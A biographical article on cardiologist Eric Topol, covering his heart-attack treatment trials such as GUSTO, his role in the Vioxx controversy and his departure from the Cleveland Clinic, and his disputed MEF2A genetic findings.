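# Eric Topol: a career from cardiology to digital medicine and AI

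## Who is Eric Topol, and how did he make his name in cardiology?

Eric Topol (born 1954) is an American cardiologist, medical researcher and author. He is executive vice president of Scripps Research, a nonprofit biomedical institute in San Diego, and the founder and director of its Translational Institute, which works on tailoring prevention and treatment to each person's genes and measurements. *Eric Topol* (2026), an interview in the European Medical Journal, also lists him as a professor at Scripps Research and a senior consultant in cardiology at the Scripps Clinic. He has written four popular books on the future of medicine and publishes a weekly newsletter, Ground Truths. At 72 he still practices, and his Scripps Health profile, *Eric Topol, MD*, lists him as accepting new patients. Many readers know him for his writing on AI, but he made his name among doctors in the 1980s and 1990s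 with trials of how to treat a heart attack in its first hours.

### Training

Topol planned to become a geneticist. At the University of Virginia, he finished a thesis in 1975 called "Prospects for Genetic Therapy in Man". In *Lessons I've Learned*, he says it took 40 years for gene therapy to become a reality. To help pay for college, he worked nights in the university hospital, changing the equipment on patients' ventilators. In Stanford Medicine's *Eric Topol on the Future of Healthy Aging* (2026), he recalls that seeing people he had expected to die doing fine a few days later persuaded him to take the extra courses for medical school.

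Topol graduated in medicine from the University of Rochester in 1979. A month there with the cardiologist Arthur Moss introduced him to cardiology. Moss spent an hour of daily rounds in the library reading journals with his team. Topol picked up the habit and still reads journals for a couple of hours most mornings, as he says in *Dr. Eric Topol*, a Leadership Matters radio interview.

When Topol began his residency at the University of California, San Francisco, he was still not planning to become a cardiologist. He expected to specialize in diabetes, a severe case of which had blinded his father at 49. Kanu Chatterjee, who ran the coronary care unit, changed his mind. Topol told Lederman and Calabrese (2026), in *Eric Topol, MD, Discusses Longevity, AI, and Evidence-Based Medicine*, that Chatterjee could judge the pressure in each chamber of the heart by touch and stethoscope, and grew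 visibly upset when a patient did badly. Chatterjee told Topol that he had to be a cardiologist. It also helped that cardiology was then, in Topol's words, "the hottest field".

Topol began a fellowship at Johns Hopkins in 1982. In February 1984 he treated a heart-attack patient there with tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA), a clot-dissolving protein made by genetic engineering. He describes this as the first use of the engineered protein in a patient. Hopkins was less enthusiastic about the other new treatment of the time, angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a narrowed artery with a balloon on a catheter. Several colleagues were ahead of him in line to learn it, so Topol trained in San Francisco instead. He then left Hopkins early to run the catheterization laboratory at the University of Michigan, where he stayed from 1985 to 1991.

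### The clot and the balloon

A heart attack usually begins when a fatty deposit cracks open in the wall of a coronary artery, one of the vessels that feed the heart muscle. Blood clots over the crack, and the clot can close the vessel within minutes. The muscle that vessel feeds then dies over hours, so the damage depends heavily on how soon blood flow returns.

In the 1980s doctors had two ways to get blood through a blocked coronary artery. One was thrombolysis, which uses a drug to dissolve the clot. Its great advantage is that a nurse can start the drip in almost any hospital. But the drug also dissolves clots that the body needs, so some patients bleed, in the worst cases into the brain, and it leaves the original narrowing in place. The other was angioplasty, which treats both the clot and the narrowing. But it needs a catheterization laboratory and a practiced team, and few hospitals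 had either in the middle of the night.

It seemed natural to combine the two treatments, giving the drug at once to open the artery and using the balloon straight afterwards to keep it open. Topol, Califf and colleagues (1987) tested this in *A randomized trial of immediate versus delayed elective angioplasty*. They gave t-PA to 386 patients, on average about three hours after symptoms began, and X-rayed their arteries 90 minutes later. The artery that had caused the heart attack was open in 288 patients (75 percent). In 197 of these, the artery was still badly narrowed and suitable for a balloon. The researchers randomly assigned 99 of them to immediate angioplasty and the other 98 to wait 7 to 10 days and have it only if they still needed it.

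Immediate angioplasty had little benefit. The artery closed again in 11 percent of the immediate group and 13 percent of the group that waited, and the heart's pumping function was about the same in both. In 14 percent of those who waited, the narrowing shrank so much within a week that they no longer needed the procedure. But 16 percent of that group needed an emergency angioplasty when their symptoms came back, while 5 percent of the immediate group needed a repeat. Bleeding was common among all 386 patients, and 18 percent needed a transfusion unrelated to bypass surgery.

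The case for sending every such patient straight to the catheterization laboratory had rested on preventing re-closure and saving muscle, and the trial showed neither benefit. Topol had changed hospitals to do angioplasty, but one of his first major results was an argument for doing less of it. The trial was too small to settle anything about deaths, and it included only patients in whom the drug had already worked. It left open how to treat the quarter whose arteries stayed shut, and whether angioplasty might work better without the drug first.

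### GUSTO

If treatment was to rely mainly on a drug, the choice of drug mattered. The new drug, t-PA, cost far more than streptokinase, an old, cheap protein from bacteria. Two very large trials, GISSI-2 and ISIS-3, had compared them and found no difference in survival. In *Breaking the thrombolytic gridlock*, Topol (1993) recalled that many experts had stopped believing any change of regimen could lower deaths further.

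By then Topol was head of cardiology at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio and chairman of GUSTO (Global Utilization of Streptokinase and Tissue Plasminogen Activator for Occluded Coronary Arteries), a trial designed to break the tie. It was based on the idea that t-PA would work better if given faster. Doctors normally infused t-PA over three hours. In GUSTO they gave it over 90 minutes, with two thirds of the dose in the first 30, and called this "accelerated" t-PA.

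*An international randomized trial comparing four thrombolytic strategies for acute myocardial infarction* (GUSTO investigators, 1993) enrolled 41,021 patients at 1,081 hospitals in 15 countries. All had arrived within six hours of their first symptoms with an electrocardiogram typical of a blocked artery, and all were to take aspirin. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to one of four treatments. These differed in the clot-dissolving drug and in whether doctors gave heparin, which keeps new clots from forming, by injection under the skin or by drip into a vein. The last column of the table comes from a smaller study inside the trial.

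| Treatment | Died within 30 days | Bleeding stroke | Artery open at 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase, heparin under the skin | 7.2% | 0.49% | 54% |
| Streptokinase, heparin by vein | 7.4% | 0.54% | 60% |
| Accelerated t-PA, heparin by vein | 6.3% | 0.72% | 81% |
| Streptokinase and t-PA together, heparin by vein | 7.0% | 0.94% | 73% |

Within a month, 7.3 percent of patients in the two streptokinase groups combined had died, compared with 6.3 percent of those on accelerated t-PA, a difference of about ten lives per 1,000 patients. The same result sounds larger as a relative reduction in deaths, which was 14 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that reduction ran from 5.9 to 21.3 percent, or roughly 4 to 16 lives per 1,000. No single doctor could notice an effect of this size, and it takes tens of thousands of patients to distinguish it from chance.

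Unlike earlier giant trials, GUSTO tried to find out why one drug did better. In *The Effects of Tissue Plasminogen Activator, Streptokinase, or Both on Coronary-Artery Patency*, the GUSTO Angiographic Investigators (1993) X-rayed the arteries of 2,431 patients at set times. At 90 minutes, the artery was open in 81 percent of those on accelerated t-PA, a much higher share than in either streptokinase group. By three hours, all four groups had similar rates. The advantage of t-PA was therefore that it opened arteries an hour or two sooner, while heart muscle was dying. Of the patients with normal flow at 90 minutes, 4.4 percent died within 30 days, compared with 8.9 percent of those with no flow.

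The trial's results on blood flow roughly account for its results on deaths. In Topol's own summary, 55 percent of patients on accelerated t-PA had full flow at 90 minutes, compared with 32 percent on the other regimens. About 4 percent of patients with full flow died, compared with 8 to 9 percent of the rest. Restoring full flow in 23 more patients out of every hundred should therefore prevent about one death, which matches the difference in the main trial. This estimate assumes that full flow explains the whole difference in survival, but patients whose arteries open easily may be healthier to begin with. Still, patients were assigned to the drugs at random, and the drug that opened arteries fastest also saved the most lives.

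The benefit also seems to have lasted. The American College of Cardiology's *Global Utilization of Streptokinase and TPA for Ocluded Arteries-I*, a summary of the GUSTO papers, includes a follow-up of 2,375 patients in which early full flow was associated with about 3 percent fewer deaths in the first month and a further 5 percent fewer between then and two years.

### The case against t-PA

The medical objection to accelerated t-PA was that it caused about two more bleeding strokes per 1,000 patients than streptokinase did. As Topol pointed out, most of these strokes were fatal, so the death rates already included them. That left about one extra survivor per 1,000 with a disabling stroke. In the t-PA group, 6.9 percent of patients died or had a disabling stroke, compared with 7.8 percent in the streptokinase groups. Including disabling strokes therefore reduces t-PA's advantage from ten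 patients per 1,000 to nine. That is a good trade for the average patient, though someone at unusual risk of bleeding could reasonably disagree.

The price of t-PA was harder to defend. A dose cost over $2,300, and nearly 200,000 Americans a year were candidates for it. Treating all of them would have cost about $460 million a year and saved about 2,000 more lives than streptokinase, or $230,000 per additional life saved before subtracting the price of streptokinase. Critics at the time asked whether $200,000 was acceptable. Some doctors proposed reserving t-PA for patients under 75 who had large infarcts or infarcts at the front of the heart and who arrived within four hours, since these patients were likely to benefit most.

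Topol replied that the trial had not been designed to pick out subgroups, and that anyone who divides data into subgroups often enough will find false patterns. He added that t-PA came out ahead in 198 of the 200 subgroups examined. His warning about false patterns is sound, but the count of 198 is weaker evidence than it looks, because every patient falls into many subgroups and the 200 comparisons are far from independent. Topol himself also noted that the benefit was greatest in high-risk patients who came early, which is close to what people who wanted to ration the drug were saying. He had the stronger argument on age, since according to the American College of Cardiology, patients over 75 died more often whichever treatment they received, but they too did better on balance with t-PA.

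GUSTO was also open-label, meaning that doctors knew which drug each patient was getting, and the protocol left most other treatment to their judgment, including whether to send someone for angioplasty or bypass surgery. Because the main result was a count of deaths, this knowledge could not bias how it was measured. It could still have affected care, since a doctor who believed in t-PA might have looked after those patients more attentively. The best answer to this concern is the artery pictures, which already showed a large difference at 90 minutes, when there had been little time for anything except the drug to have an effect.

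A narrower question is why earlier trials had found no advantage for t-PA. GUSTO changed both the speed of the t-PA infusion and the heparin given with it, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. Topol stressed the speed of the infusion, while the American College of Cardiology's summary attributes the earlier failures to too little heparin.

### How the balloon won after all

In 1993, only 55 percent of patients on the best regimen had full blood flow at 90 minutes. Topol ended his account that year by hoping that medicine would one day achieve this in more than 90 percent of patients within half an hour, and he expected better drugs to make that possible.

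The GUSTO IIb Angioplasty Substudy Investigators (1997), in *A Clinical Trial Comparing Primary Coronary Angioplasty with Tissue Plasminogen Activator*, randomly assigned 1,138 patients at 57 hospitals to accelerated t-PA or to primary angioplasty, meaning angioplasty instead of the drug. Angioplasty restored full flow in 73 percent of patients by the stricter of two readings. Within 30 days, 13.7 percent of the t-PA group had died, had another heart attack or suffered a disabling stroke, compared with 9.6 percent of the angioplasty group. Death rates alone were 7.0 percent with t-PA and 5.7 percent with angioplasty, and chance could easily explain that gap in a trial this size. By six months, the difference in the combined outcome was no longer statistically significant.

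This is consistent with the 1987 trial, in which every patient had already received a strong dose of t-PA and the drug had opened the artery, so angioplasty had little to add. In GUSTO IIb, the balloon itself opened the artery. The investigators concluded only that angioplasty was an excellent alternative at experienced centers that could do it promptly, and thrombolysis remained standard care. Over the following years, further trials, metal stents to hold the artery open and faster ambulance systems shifted treatment toward angioplasty. Guidelines in the United States and Europe now prefer primary angioplasty when a team can perform it within about two hours, and keep thrombolysis for patients who live too far from one. The regimen that won GUSTO is therefore a second choice in most rich countries today. But GUSTO also established the principle of restoring full flow as early as possible,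 which is why hospitals now measure the time from a patient's arrival to the use of the balloon.

### Cleveland

Topol was 36 when he took over cardiology at the Cleveland Clinic in 1991. The hospital was famous for bypass surgery, and surgeons dominated it. Fred Loop, the heart surgeon who recruited him, wanted the hospital's cardiology to be as strong as its surgery. Topol held the post for 14 years, led a series of international drug trials after GUSTO, and started a bank of patients' DNA in the mid-1990s.

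The Clinic became the top heart hospital in U.S. News & World Report's yearly ranking in 1995 and stayed there for the rest of Topol's time. His Scripps Health profile credits him with the rise. Topol surely deserves some of the credit, since cardiology was the weaker half of the heart program when he arrived and the Clinic reached first place within four years. But the ranking covers cardiology and heart surgery together, and Loop's surgeons were among the best known in the world before Topol came. In those years the ranking also relied heavily on a survey of specialists' opinions, which reflect fame as well as results. And the Clinic kept first place long after he left. Topol told Leadership Matters that it "took lots of recruitment and a lot of great people".

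The medical school is more clearly Topol's work. He and his allies proposed it to the Clinic's doctors at a meeting in 2001, but the doctors rejected it because they thought students would slow them down. He went ahead in 2002, and the Cleveland Clinic Lerner College of Medicine, part of Case Western Reserve University, took its first class in 2004. Topol was its provost until a public dispute ended his time at the Clinic.

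### Honors

Topol's honors measure different things, though his biographies tend to list them together. Some reflect the judgment of other experts. The Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, elected him in 2004. Its current members choose new ones for major contributions to medicine and public health. He also belongs to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, founded in 1780, which draws members from a broader range of fields. Its 2026 class of 252 included novelists and film actors as well as scientists, according to the academy's *Electing New Members* (2026). In November 2026 he received the James B. Herrick Award for achievement in clinical cardiology at the American Heart Association's annual meeting, the first he had attended in 16 years.

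*Missed Opportunities in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Topol, 2026) reproduces the introduction Topol received at that meeting, which credited him with more than 1,300 papers and 400,000 citations and placed him among the ten most cited researchers in medicine. Those numbers are unusually high even for someone who has published since the 1970s. Researchers who run big trials tend to have higher counts, because such trials produce many papers, other doctors have to cite them, and each co-author gets the full count.

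Media lists reflect editors' views of who is prominent. Time magazine put Topol on its first TIME100 Health list in 2024, and Landi (2026) profiled him in *Eric Topol* as a "Leadership Honoree" of the Fierce 50, a list from a group of trade publications. Medscape, a news site for doctors, once ranked him 23rd among the 50 most influential physicians in history, but this ranking deserves the least weight. He was Medscape's editor-in-chief at the time, and its editors did not explain how they compiled the list, as his employer, Scripps Health, noted in *Scripps Cardiologist Included Among 50 Most Influential Physicians in History*.

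In 1993 Topol and more than 970 co-authors also won the Ig Nobel Prize for literature, a joke award for real research, because their ten-page GUSTO paper had about a hundred times as many authors as pages. Topol had held strict views on authorship as a trainee, when he and Chatterjee wrote up four patients with an uncommon kind of heart attack and the paper ended up with nine authors. Chatterjee replied "Eric, welcome to academics" when Topol said that the two of them had done all the work and asked who the other seven were.

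## Why did Topol leave the Cleveland Clinic?

Topol left the Cleveland Clinic in February 2006 after two overlapping disputes. One was with the drug company Merck over its painkiller Vioxx, which he had been warning since 2001 posed risks to the heart. The other was with the Clinic's chief executive, the heart surgeon Delos "Toby" Cosgrove, over investments in companies whose products the Clinic was testing. In December 2005, two days after a jury heard Topol's testimony against Merck, the Clinic removed him as provost and chief academic officer of its medical school. Topol believed his criticism of Merck had played a part, but the Clinic said the timing was a coincidence.

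### How a painkiller could cause clots

Vioxx (rofecoxib) and its competitor Celebrex (celecoxib) are COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers designed to cause less stomach damage. Older anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block both COX-2, an enzyme that contributes to pain and swelling in inflamed tissue, and COX-1, a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining. Blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain with less bleeding.

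Both enzymes also affect clotting. In platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, COX-1 makes thromboxane, which causes platelets to clump and blood vessels to narrow. COX-2 makes prostacyclin, which widens vessels and reduces clumping. The older drugs lower both substances to some degree. A COX-2 inhibitor lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which could make clots more likely.

In theory, the drugs might also have protected the heart, because inflammation contributes to the fatty deposits in arteries. Only trials could show which effect mattered more. In August 2001, *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, by the Clinic cardiologists Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, reviewed the existing trials. The paper began the dispute with Merck.

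### The 2001 paper

The most important evidence came from VIGOR, a Merck trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day and half took naproxen, and none were supposed to take aspirin. Merck designed the trial to count stomach problems. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a later review of Vioxx and similar drugs, reports that Vioxx roughly halved the serious ones. But the trial's safety board noticed more heart problems in one group and asked that specialists judge each case without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

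These specialists confirmed serious clotting events, such as heart attacks, strokes and sudden deaths, in 45 of 4,047 patients on Vioxx (1.1 percent) and 20 of 4,029 on naproxen (0.5 percent). About six more patients per 1,000 had an event on Vioxx over a typical follow-up of nine months. The relative risk was 2.38 (95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00), slightly higher than the ratio of the two percentages because the calculation also accounted for when events happened.

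Merck did not dispute the difference but said that naproxen had protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out, and laboratory tests gave the idea some support. Mukherjee and colleagues cited tests in which naproxen reduced platelet clumping by 93 percent, about as much as low-dose aspirin, compared with about 80 percent for ibuprofen and about 40 percent for diclofenac, another older painkiller. This difference between the drugs might explain why Celebrex had shown no significant excess of heart problems in CLASS, a trial of similar size that compared it with ibuprofen and diclofenac and also allowed patients to take aspirin.

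However, if Vioxx did no harm, naproxen must have prevented about 58 percent of serious clotting events in VIGOR. Aspirin prevents a much smaller share in people without known heart disease.

Neither VIGOR nor CLASS had a placebo group, so the three cardiologists used 23,407 people who had received placebo in four aspirin trials as a comparison. The annual heart-attack rate was 0.52 percent in that group, 0.74 percent on Vioxx in VIGOR, and 0.80 percent on Celebrex in CLASS. Both drugs' rates differed significantly from the placebo rate, and the cardiologists presented the differences as a sign that the drugs themselves might promote clots.

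This was the weakest part of the paper. Every patient in VIGOR had rheumatoid arthritis, which raises the risk of a heart attack, while the people in the aspirin trials had joined for other reasons. The disease alone could plausibly explain a gap of two heart attacks per 1,000 people a year. A significance test accounts only for chance, not for differences between the patients being compared. The method also made Celebrex look slightly worse than Vioxx, although only Vioxx had shown a clear excess of heart attacks in its own randomized trial.

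The paper acknowledged that such comparisons are "always problematic" and that nobody had planned these trials to measure heart attacks. It called the results a "cautionary flag", urged care with patients at risk of heart disease and asked for a trial designed to settle the question. In *COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Risk*, Mandell (2001) introduced a debate on the paper in the Clinic's journal. Mandell, a Clinic rheumatologist who disclosed ties to Merck and other drug companies, wrote that even the paper's critic in the debate, John Lipani, wanted a proper trial.

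### What later trials found

Merck never ran the trial in heart patients that Topol wanted, and said it would have been unethical. Evidence that Vioxx itself raised the risk of heart attack and stroke came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had started to see whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Karha and Topol (2004) described the result in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*. The trial was planned to last three years, and about 2,600 people took either a placebo or 25 mg of Vioxx a day, half the dose used in VIGOR. Of those on Vioxx, 3.5 percent had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 percent on placebo. That is about 16 extra cases per 1,000 people, and naproxen could not explain the difference because nobody in the comparison group was taking it. A large study of Medicaid patients in Tennessee had also found that naproxen protected the heart only mildly.

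Celebrex took much longer to test. PRECISION, a trial led by Nissen and published in 2016, compared it with naproxen and ibuprofen in about 24,000 arthritis patients at raised risk of heart disease. In the main analysis, 2.3 percent of those on Celebrex died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 2.5 percent on naproxen and 2.7 percent on ibuprofen. At ordinary doses, Celebrex was no worse for the heart than the older drugs. But most patients stopped taking their assigned drug before the trial ended, and the typical dose was about a quarter of that in CLASS. PRECISION also had no placebo group, so it could not show that Celebrex was harmless. An earlier trial in people with colon growths had found more heart problems on high doses of Celebrex than on placebo.

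The 2001 warning was therefore right about Vioxx. It was also right about Celebrex at high doses, but the paper's suggestion that the two drugs carried a similar risk does not fit the later evidence.

### Merck withdraws Vioxx

Merck took Vioxx off the market on September 30, 2004, because of the APPROVe results. More than 80 million people had taken the drug, and its yearly sales had passed $2.5 billion, Topol (2004) wrote three weeks later in *Failing the Public Health*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. He blamed both Merck and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved Vioxx in 1999. In an October 2 New York Times article, quoted in the Center for Effective Government's *Vioxx*, he had already accused Merck of avoiding studies of heart patients while spending at least $100 million a year on advertising to consumers, and had called the FDA "a bystander".

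Karha and Topol wrote that the FDA's delay had very likely contributed to tens of thousands of heart attacks and strokes. At the rate seen in APPROVe, a million people taking Vioxx for three years would have about 16,000 extra heart attacks and strokes, so a few million long-term users would be enough to account for that many. But many patients took the drug only occasionally, and no trial had measured their risk. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told a Senate hearing that the available data could not support any estimate, according to the Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter on the company's behalf, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that Merck had acted improperly "simply false".

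### The hedge fund

That December, McLean (2004) reported in the Fortune article *A Bitter Pill for One Merck Critic* that Topol had advised a $176 million hedge fund that profited when Merck's shares fell. The fund's managers, Great Point Partners, had told investors that their advisers would give them a "heads up" before major medical meetings. In their summary of September 2004 results, the managers mentioned Topol's warnings about Vioxx and noted that they had been on the right side of the bet.

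Topol said he had not known about the fund's investments, had never given it advance information and had no money in it. He had received what he called a "nominal" yearly fee, and he resigned as an adviser when Fortune told him how the managers were describing his role. California Healthline's *Some Prescription Drug Experts Question FDA Approval Process* says he began advising the fund in 2003. That was two years after the JAMA paper, so the fee cannot explain why he first raised the alarm. The documents were also sales material, and the managers had reason to exaggerate what a famous cardiologist did for them. Still, Topol had a conflict of interest, even if he knew nothing of the bet, because he was taking money from investors who were betting against a company he criticized in public.

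McLean also described his work for Forbes Medi-Tech, a small Canadian company with a cholesterol drug. Topol chaired its advisory board and held options on a million shares. When the company announced trial results in 2004, its press release quoted him saying the drug had lowered cholesterol by a statistically significant amount. But the reduction fell short of what the FDA required, and the share price plunged. Topol later called the results "disappointing" and gave up the options when he left the board. This case reflects worse on him than the hedge fund does, because he had lent his name to a favorable account of a drug in which he had a financial stake.

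In January 2005 Topol wrote to drug and device companies to end his paid consulting. KFF Health News' *Cleveland Clinic's Topol Severs Ties to Health, Drug Companies* lists Eli Lilly, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Sanofi-Aventis among them. He said he had long been considering this and that the hedge fund story was not the only reason. He still planned to advise companies without pay and to work on company-sponsored trials, with payment going to the Clinic. He did not ask his colleagues to follow him, because he thought the chief academic officer had a special duty to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. He took on company roles again after he left Cleveland.

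### The testimony

By late 2005 Merck faced about 7,000 lawsuits over Vioxx. Topol had refused to work for either side, but lawyers subpoenaed him on behalf of the widow of Richard Irvin, a Florida man who had died of a heart attack after about a month on the drug. On December 3 the jurors in Houston watched a recording of his testimony. *Vioxx Jury Hears Misconduct Charge Against Merck* (Prakash, 2005) described him as a reluctant witness, and his reluctance may have made him more credible.

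His testimony was much harsher than the 2001 paper. According to CBS News' *Doctor* (2005), Topol accused Merck of "scientific misconduct" because the published report of VIGOR contained fewer deaths and heart attacks than the FDA's records. He also said there was no basis for the idea that naproxen had a "magical protective effect," although his own paper had reported its effect on platelets and called it protective of the heart. He said an unpublished 1999 trial had found a 760 percent excess of heart attacks on Vioxx. The description fits a study covered in the 2001 paper, with six serious heart or circulatory events on Vioxx, two on an older painkiller and one on placebo, which are too few for a percentage to mean much. Under cross-examination, Topol conceded that he had originally called the difference statistically insignificant, and said he had not had all the data then.

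His charge about VIGOR soon gained support. On December 8 the editors of the New England Journal of Medicine published an "Expression of Concern" about the trial report. They wrote that Merck had deleted data on three heart attacks and other events before submitting the report, according to HealthDay's *Vioxx drama echoes earlier concerns about missing data*. Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's cutoff date for reporting such events.

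Topol also testified that Alise Reicin, a Merck research executive, had visited him before the 2001 paper appeared and warned that he would be "embarrassed" if he published it. Reicin testified that she had only presented Merck's view of the data, according to the Vioxx Plaintiffs News Center's *Merck exec denies pressuring doctor over Vioxx* (2005). Topol also said that Gilmartin had complained about him to Malachi Mixon, the chairman of the Clinic's board, in October 2004. Topol was describing a call between two other people, and Merck denied that Gilmartin had contacted the Clinic. Merck had, however, complained about other critics. Prakash (2005) had reported in June that Louis Sherwood, a Merck executive, called senior academics at eight institutions about researchers who criticized Vioxx. Sherwood denied making threats, and a lawyer for Merck said Sherwood was speaking to them as a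 fellow academic.

Despite Topol's testimony, the first jury could not agree, and Merck won the retrial (Tigar, 2016, *The Vioxx Litigation*). The case was difficult partly because Irvin had taken Vioxx so briefly. Merck maintained that the risk appeared only after 18 months, while Topol said it could appear at any time and pointed to VIGOR, where the two groups' results had begun to differ within 30 days. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault.

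### The demotion

On December 5, 2005, the Clinic removed Topol from both academic posts, though he remained chairman of cardiology (Voreacos and Feeley, *Vioxx witness fired from top posts*, 2005). Cosgrove called it a "streamlining move, nothing more". Topol said it was "a little hard to believe it was a coincidence" in an interview quoted in *The "Whiff of Corruption"* (Health Care Renewal, 2005), but he did not say that Merck was the only reason. His appointment would have expired at the end of the month anyway, and he asked why the Clinic had rushed to act before its trustees had approved the change. The trustees confirmed it about a week later.

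A third explanation emerged when the Wall Street Journal investigated the Clinic's finances. Health Care Renewal's *Was Topol Fired for Investigating Conflicts of Interest at the Cleveland Clinic?* (2005), a blog post that sided with Topol, summarized the Journal's findings. The Clinic had put $25 million into a venture capital fund that Cosgrove helped manage. In 2002 the fund invested $3 million in AtriCure, which made a device for treating an irregular heartbeat. Cosgrove joined AtriCure's board and stood to earn royalties on another device he had developed for it. The Clinic's surgeons, including Cosgrove, used and promoted the company's equipment without telling patients about these ties.

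Topol sat on the Clinic's conflict-of-interest committee, which learned of the investments in the winter of 2004–05 and began to look into Cosgrove's role. In February 2005 the Clinic's ethics board asked researchers to pause trials of products from AtriCure and two other companies in which the fund had invested. The trials resumed in May with reworded consent forms, and Cosgrove left AtriCure's board. When Topol lost his academic posts, he also lost his seats on the conflict-of-interest committee and the Clinic's board of governors.

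The quarrel with Cosgrove explains the demotion better than the testimony does. The Clinic had put up with Topol's attacks on Merck for four years and, by his account, a complaint from Merck's chief executive 14 months earlier. Cosgrove had a direct reason to want Topol off the committee. The two may already have been rivals, since Cosgrove had beaten Topol to the top job in 2004, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Topol to leave Cleveland Clinic*. This explanation is inferred from motive and timing, and the testimony may still have affected when Cosgrove acted.

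### The departure and the new rules

Topol resigned as chairman of cardiology in February 2006. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that his relationship with Cosgrove had broken down over conflicts of interest in research, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cleveland Clinic Resignation* (2006). In a Cleveland Clinic press release, Cosgrove praised Topol's "exceptional academic integrity" and Topol thanked Cosgrove for his support. The release also listed the discovery of safety problems with Vioxx among Topol's achievements. Privately, Topol had hired Mark Lanier, the lawyer who had won a $253 million jury verdict against Merck the previous summer. Topol moved to the genetics department at Case Western Reserve University, stayed in charge of a $17 million federal grant on the genetics of heart attacks, and left for Scripps within about a year.

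The Clinic had meanwhile asked a Chicago law firm to review its policies. In the month Topol resigned, the firm's preliminary findings were that the Clinic's drive for innovation had outweighed its need for transparency. New rules followed in May. KFF Health News' *Cleveland Clinic Board Revises Conflict-of-Interest Policies* reported that trustees would now oversee conflicts of interest, which committees of doctors had mostly handled until then. Doctors with ties to a company could no longer take part in decisions to buy its products.

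The Clinic also planned a database of financial interests but did not intend to show it to patients. In Ideastream Public Media's *New Clinic Conflict of Interest Policy*, Adil Shamoo, who edited a journal on research ethics, said the Clinic's published statement "really says nothing". In December 2008 the Clinic began publicly disclosing its doctors' industry ties, at first without the amounts, according to KFF Health News' *Cleveland Clinic Begins Public Disclosure of Physician-Industry Relationships*.

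## What did Topol's genomic and digital research find?

Topol's genetic research began at the Cleveland Clinic with a search for inherited causes of heart attacks. Its best-known result was a 2003 claim that a mutation in a gene called MEF2A causes coronary disease, which later studies have not confirmed. At Scripps he turned to whole genomes, smartphones and wearable sensors. That work improved the prediction and detection of disease, but it rarely tested whether anyone became healthier.

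### Families and patients

The Cleveland Clinic had two gene collections, begun in 1995 and 2001, though Topol's biographies usually mention a gene bank founded in 1996. GeneQuest, the older, enrolled more than 2,000 people from 500 families in which several members had developed coronary disease early. GeneBank enrolled patients who came in for cardiac catheterization. In Cath Lab Digest's *Genebank* (2003), GeneBank's manager, Patricia Welsh, credited Topol with the idea. Nurses took blood during the procedure, and the staff linked each sample to the patient's medical history and artery images. They left the genetic study out of the patient's chart to protect privacy. The Clinic also agreed to share data and blood from 2,800 patients with the drug company Millennium Pharmaceuticals.

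The two collections suited different ways of linking a gene to a disease. Parents pass on DNA in long blocks, so in a family with many sick members, researchers can look for a block that the sick relatives share and the healthy ones lack. This works best when one rare mutation accounts for most of the risk, but a block can contain dozens of genes. Researchers can also compare unrelated patients with healthy people and look for a variant that is more common in the patients. These comparisons can detect smaller effects, but they need many participants, and the two groups must have similar ancestry.

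### MEF2A

In their 2003 paper in Science, Qing Wang, Topol and colleagues used the family method to study 21 members of an Iowa family, 13 of whom had coronary disease or had suffered a heart attack. The results pointed to a region of chromosome 15 that contained about 93 genes. Assuming that a single dominant gene caused the disease, the data were about 15,000 times more likely if that gene lay in the region than if it did not. The team examined only MEF2A, which is active in the blood vessels of mouse embryos, and found that the affected relatives were missing 21 letters of its DNA. None of 119 unrelated people with clear arteries had the deletion, and it weakened the gene's protein in laboratory tests.

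In Cleveland Clinic's *Researchers Find First Heart Attack Gene*, Topol said that people with the MEF2A deletion had "essentially a 100-percent chance" of a heart attack or coronary disease. The following year, the group reported three other changes in the gene in 4 of 207 patients and in none of 191 people with clear arteries. They estimated that such mutations caused about 2 percent of coronary disease. When the Clinic announced a federal grant in early 2005, it misreported the figure as 2 percent of the population.

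That April, Weng, Kavaslar and colleagues reported in *Lack of MEF2A mutations in coronary artery disease* that none of 300 Canadians with early coronary disease had the deletion. One of 300 older people without the disease had it, as did 2 of another 1,521 people with no sign of the disease. In the family of the first carrier, a 71-year-old woman, three elderly people had the deletion but no early disease, and two relatives with early disease did not have the deletion.

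The geneticists Altshuler and Hirschhorn (2005) explained in a commentary that the original evidence had also been weaker than it looked. The Cleveland team had found the deletion by searching a stretch of DNA that the sick relatives already shared, so almost any rare change there would have appeared to be inherited along with the disease. Nobody had checked the other 92 or so genes in that stretch. Because coronary disease is common, a large family can also have many cases by chance, without any single gene causing them.

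Wang, Rao and Topol objected in *Miscues on the “lack of MEF2A mutations” in coronary artery disease* that the Canadian researchers had not X-rayed the arteries of their healthy subjects, some of whom were only about 40. This was a fair point, since people can have coronary disease for years without symptoms. They also argued that some carriers might never develop the disease, as happens with other inherited heart conditions. But Topol had told the public 18 months earlier that carriers were almost certain to develop it.

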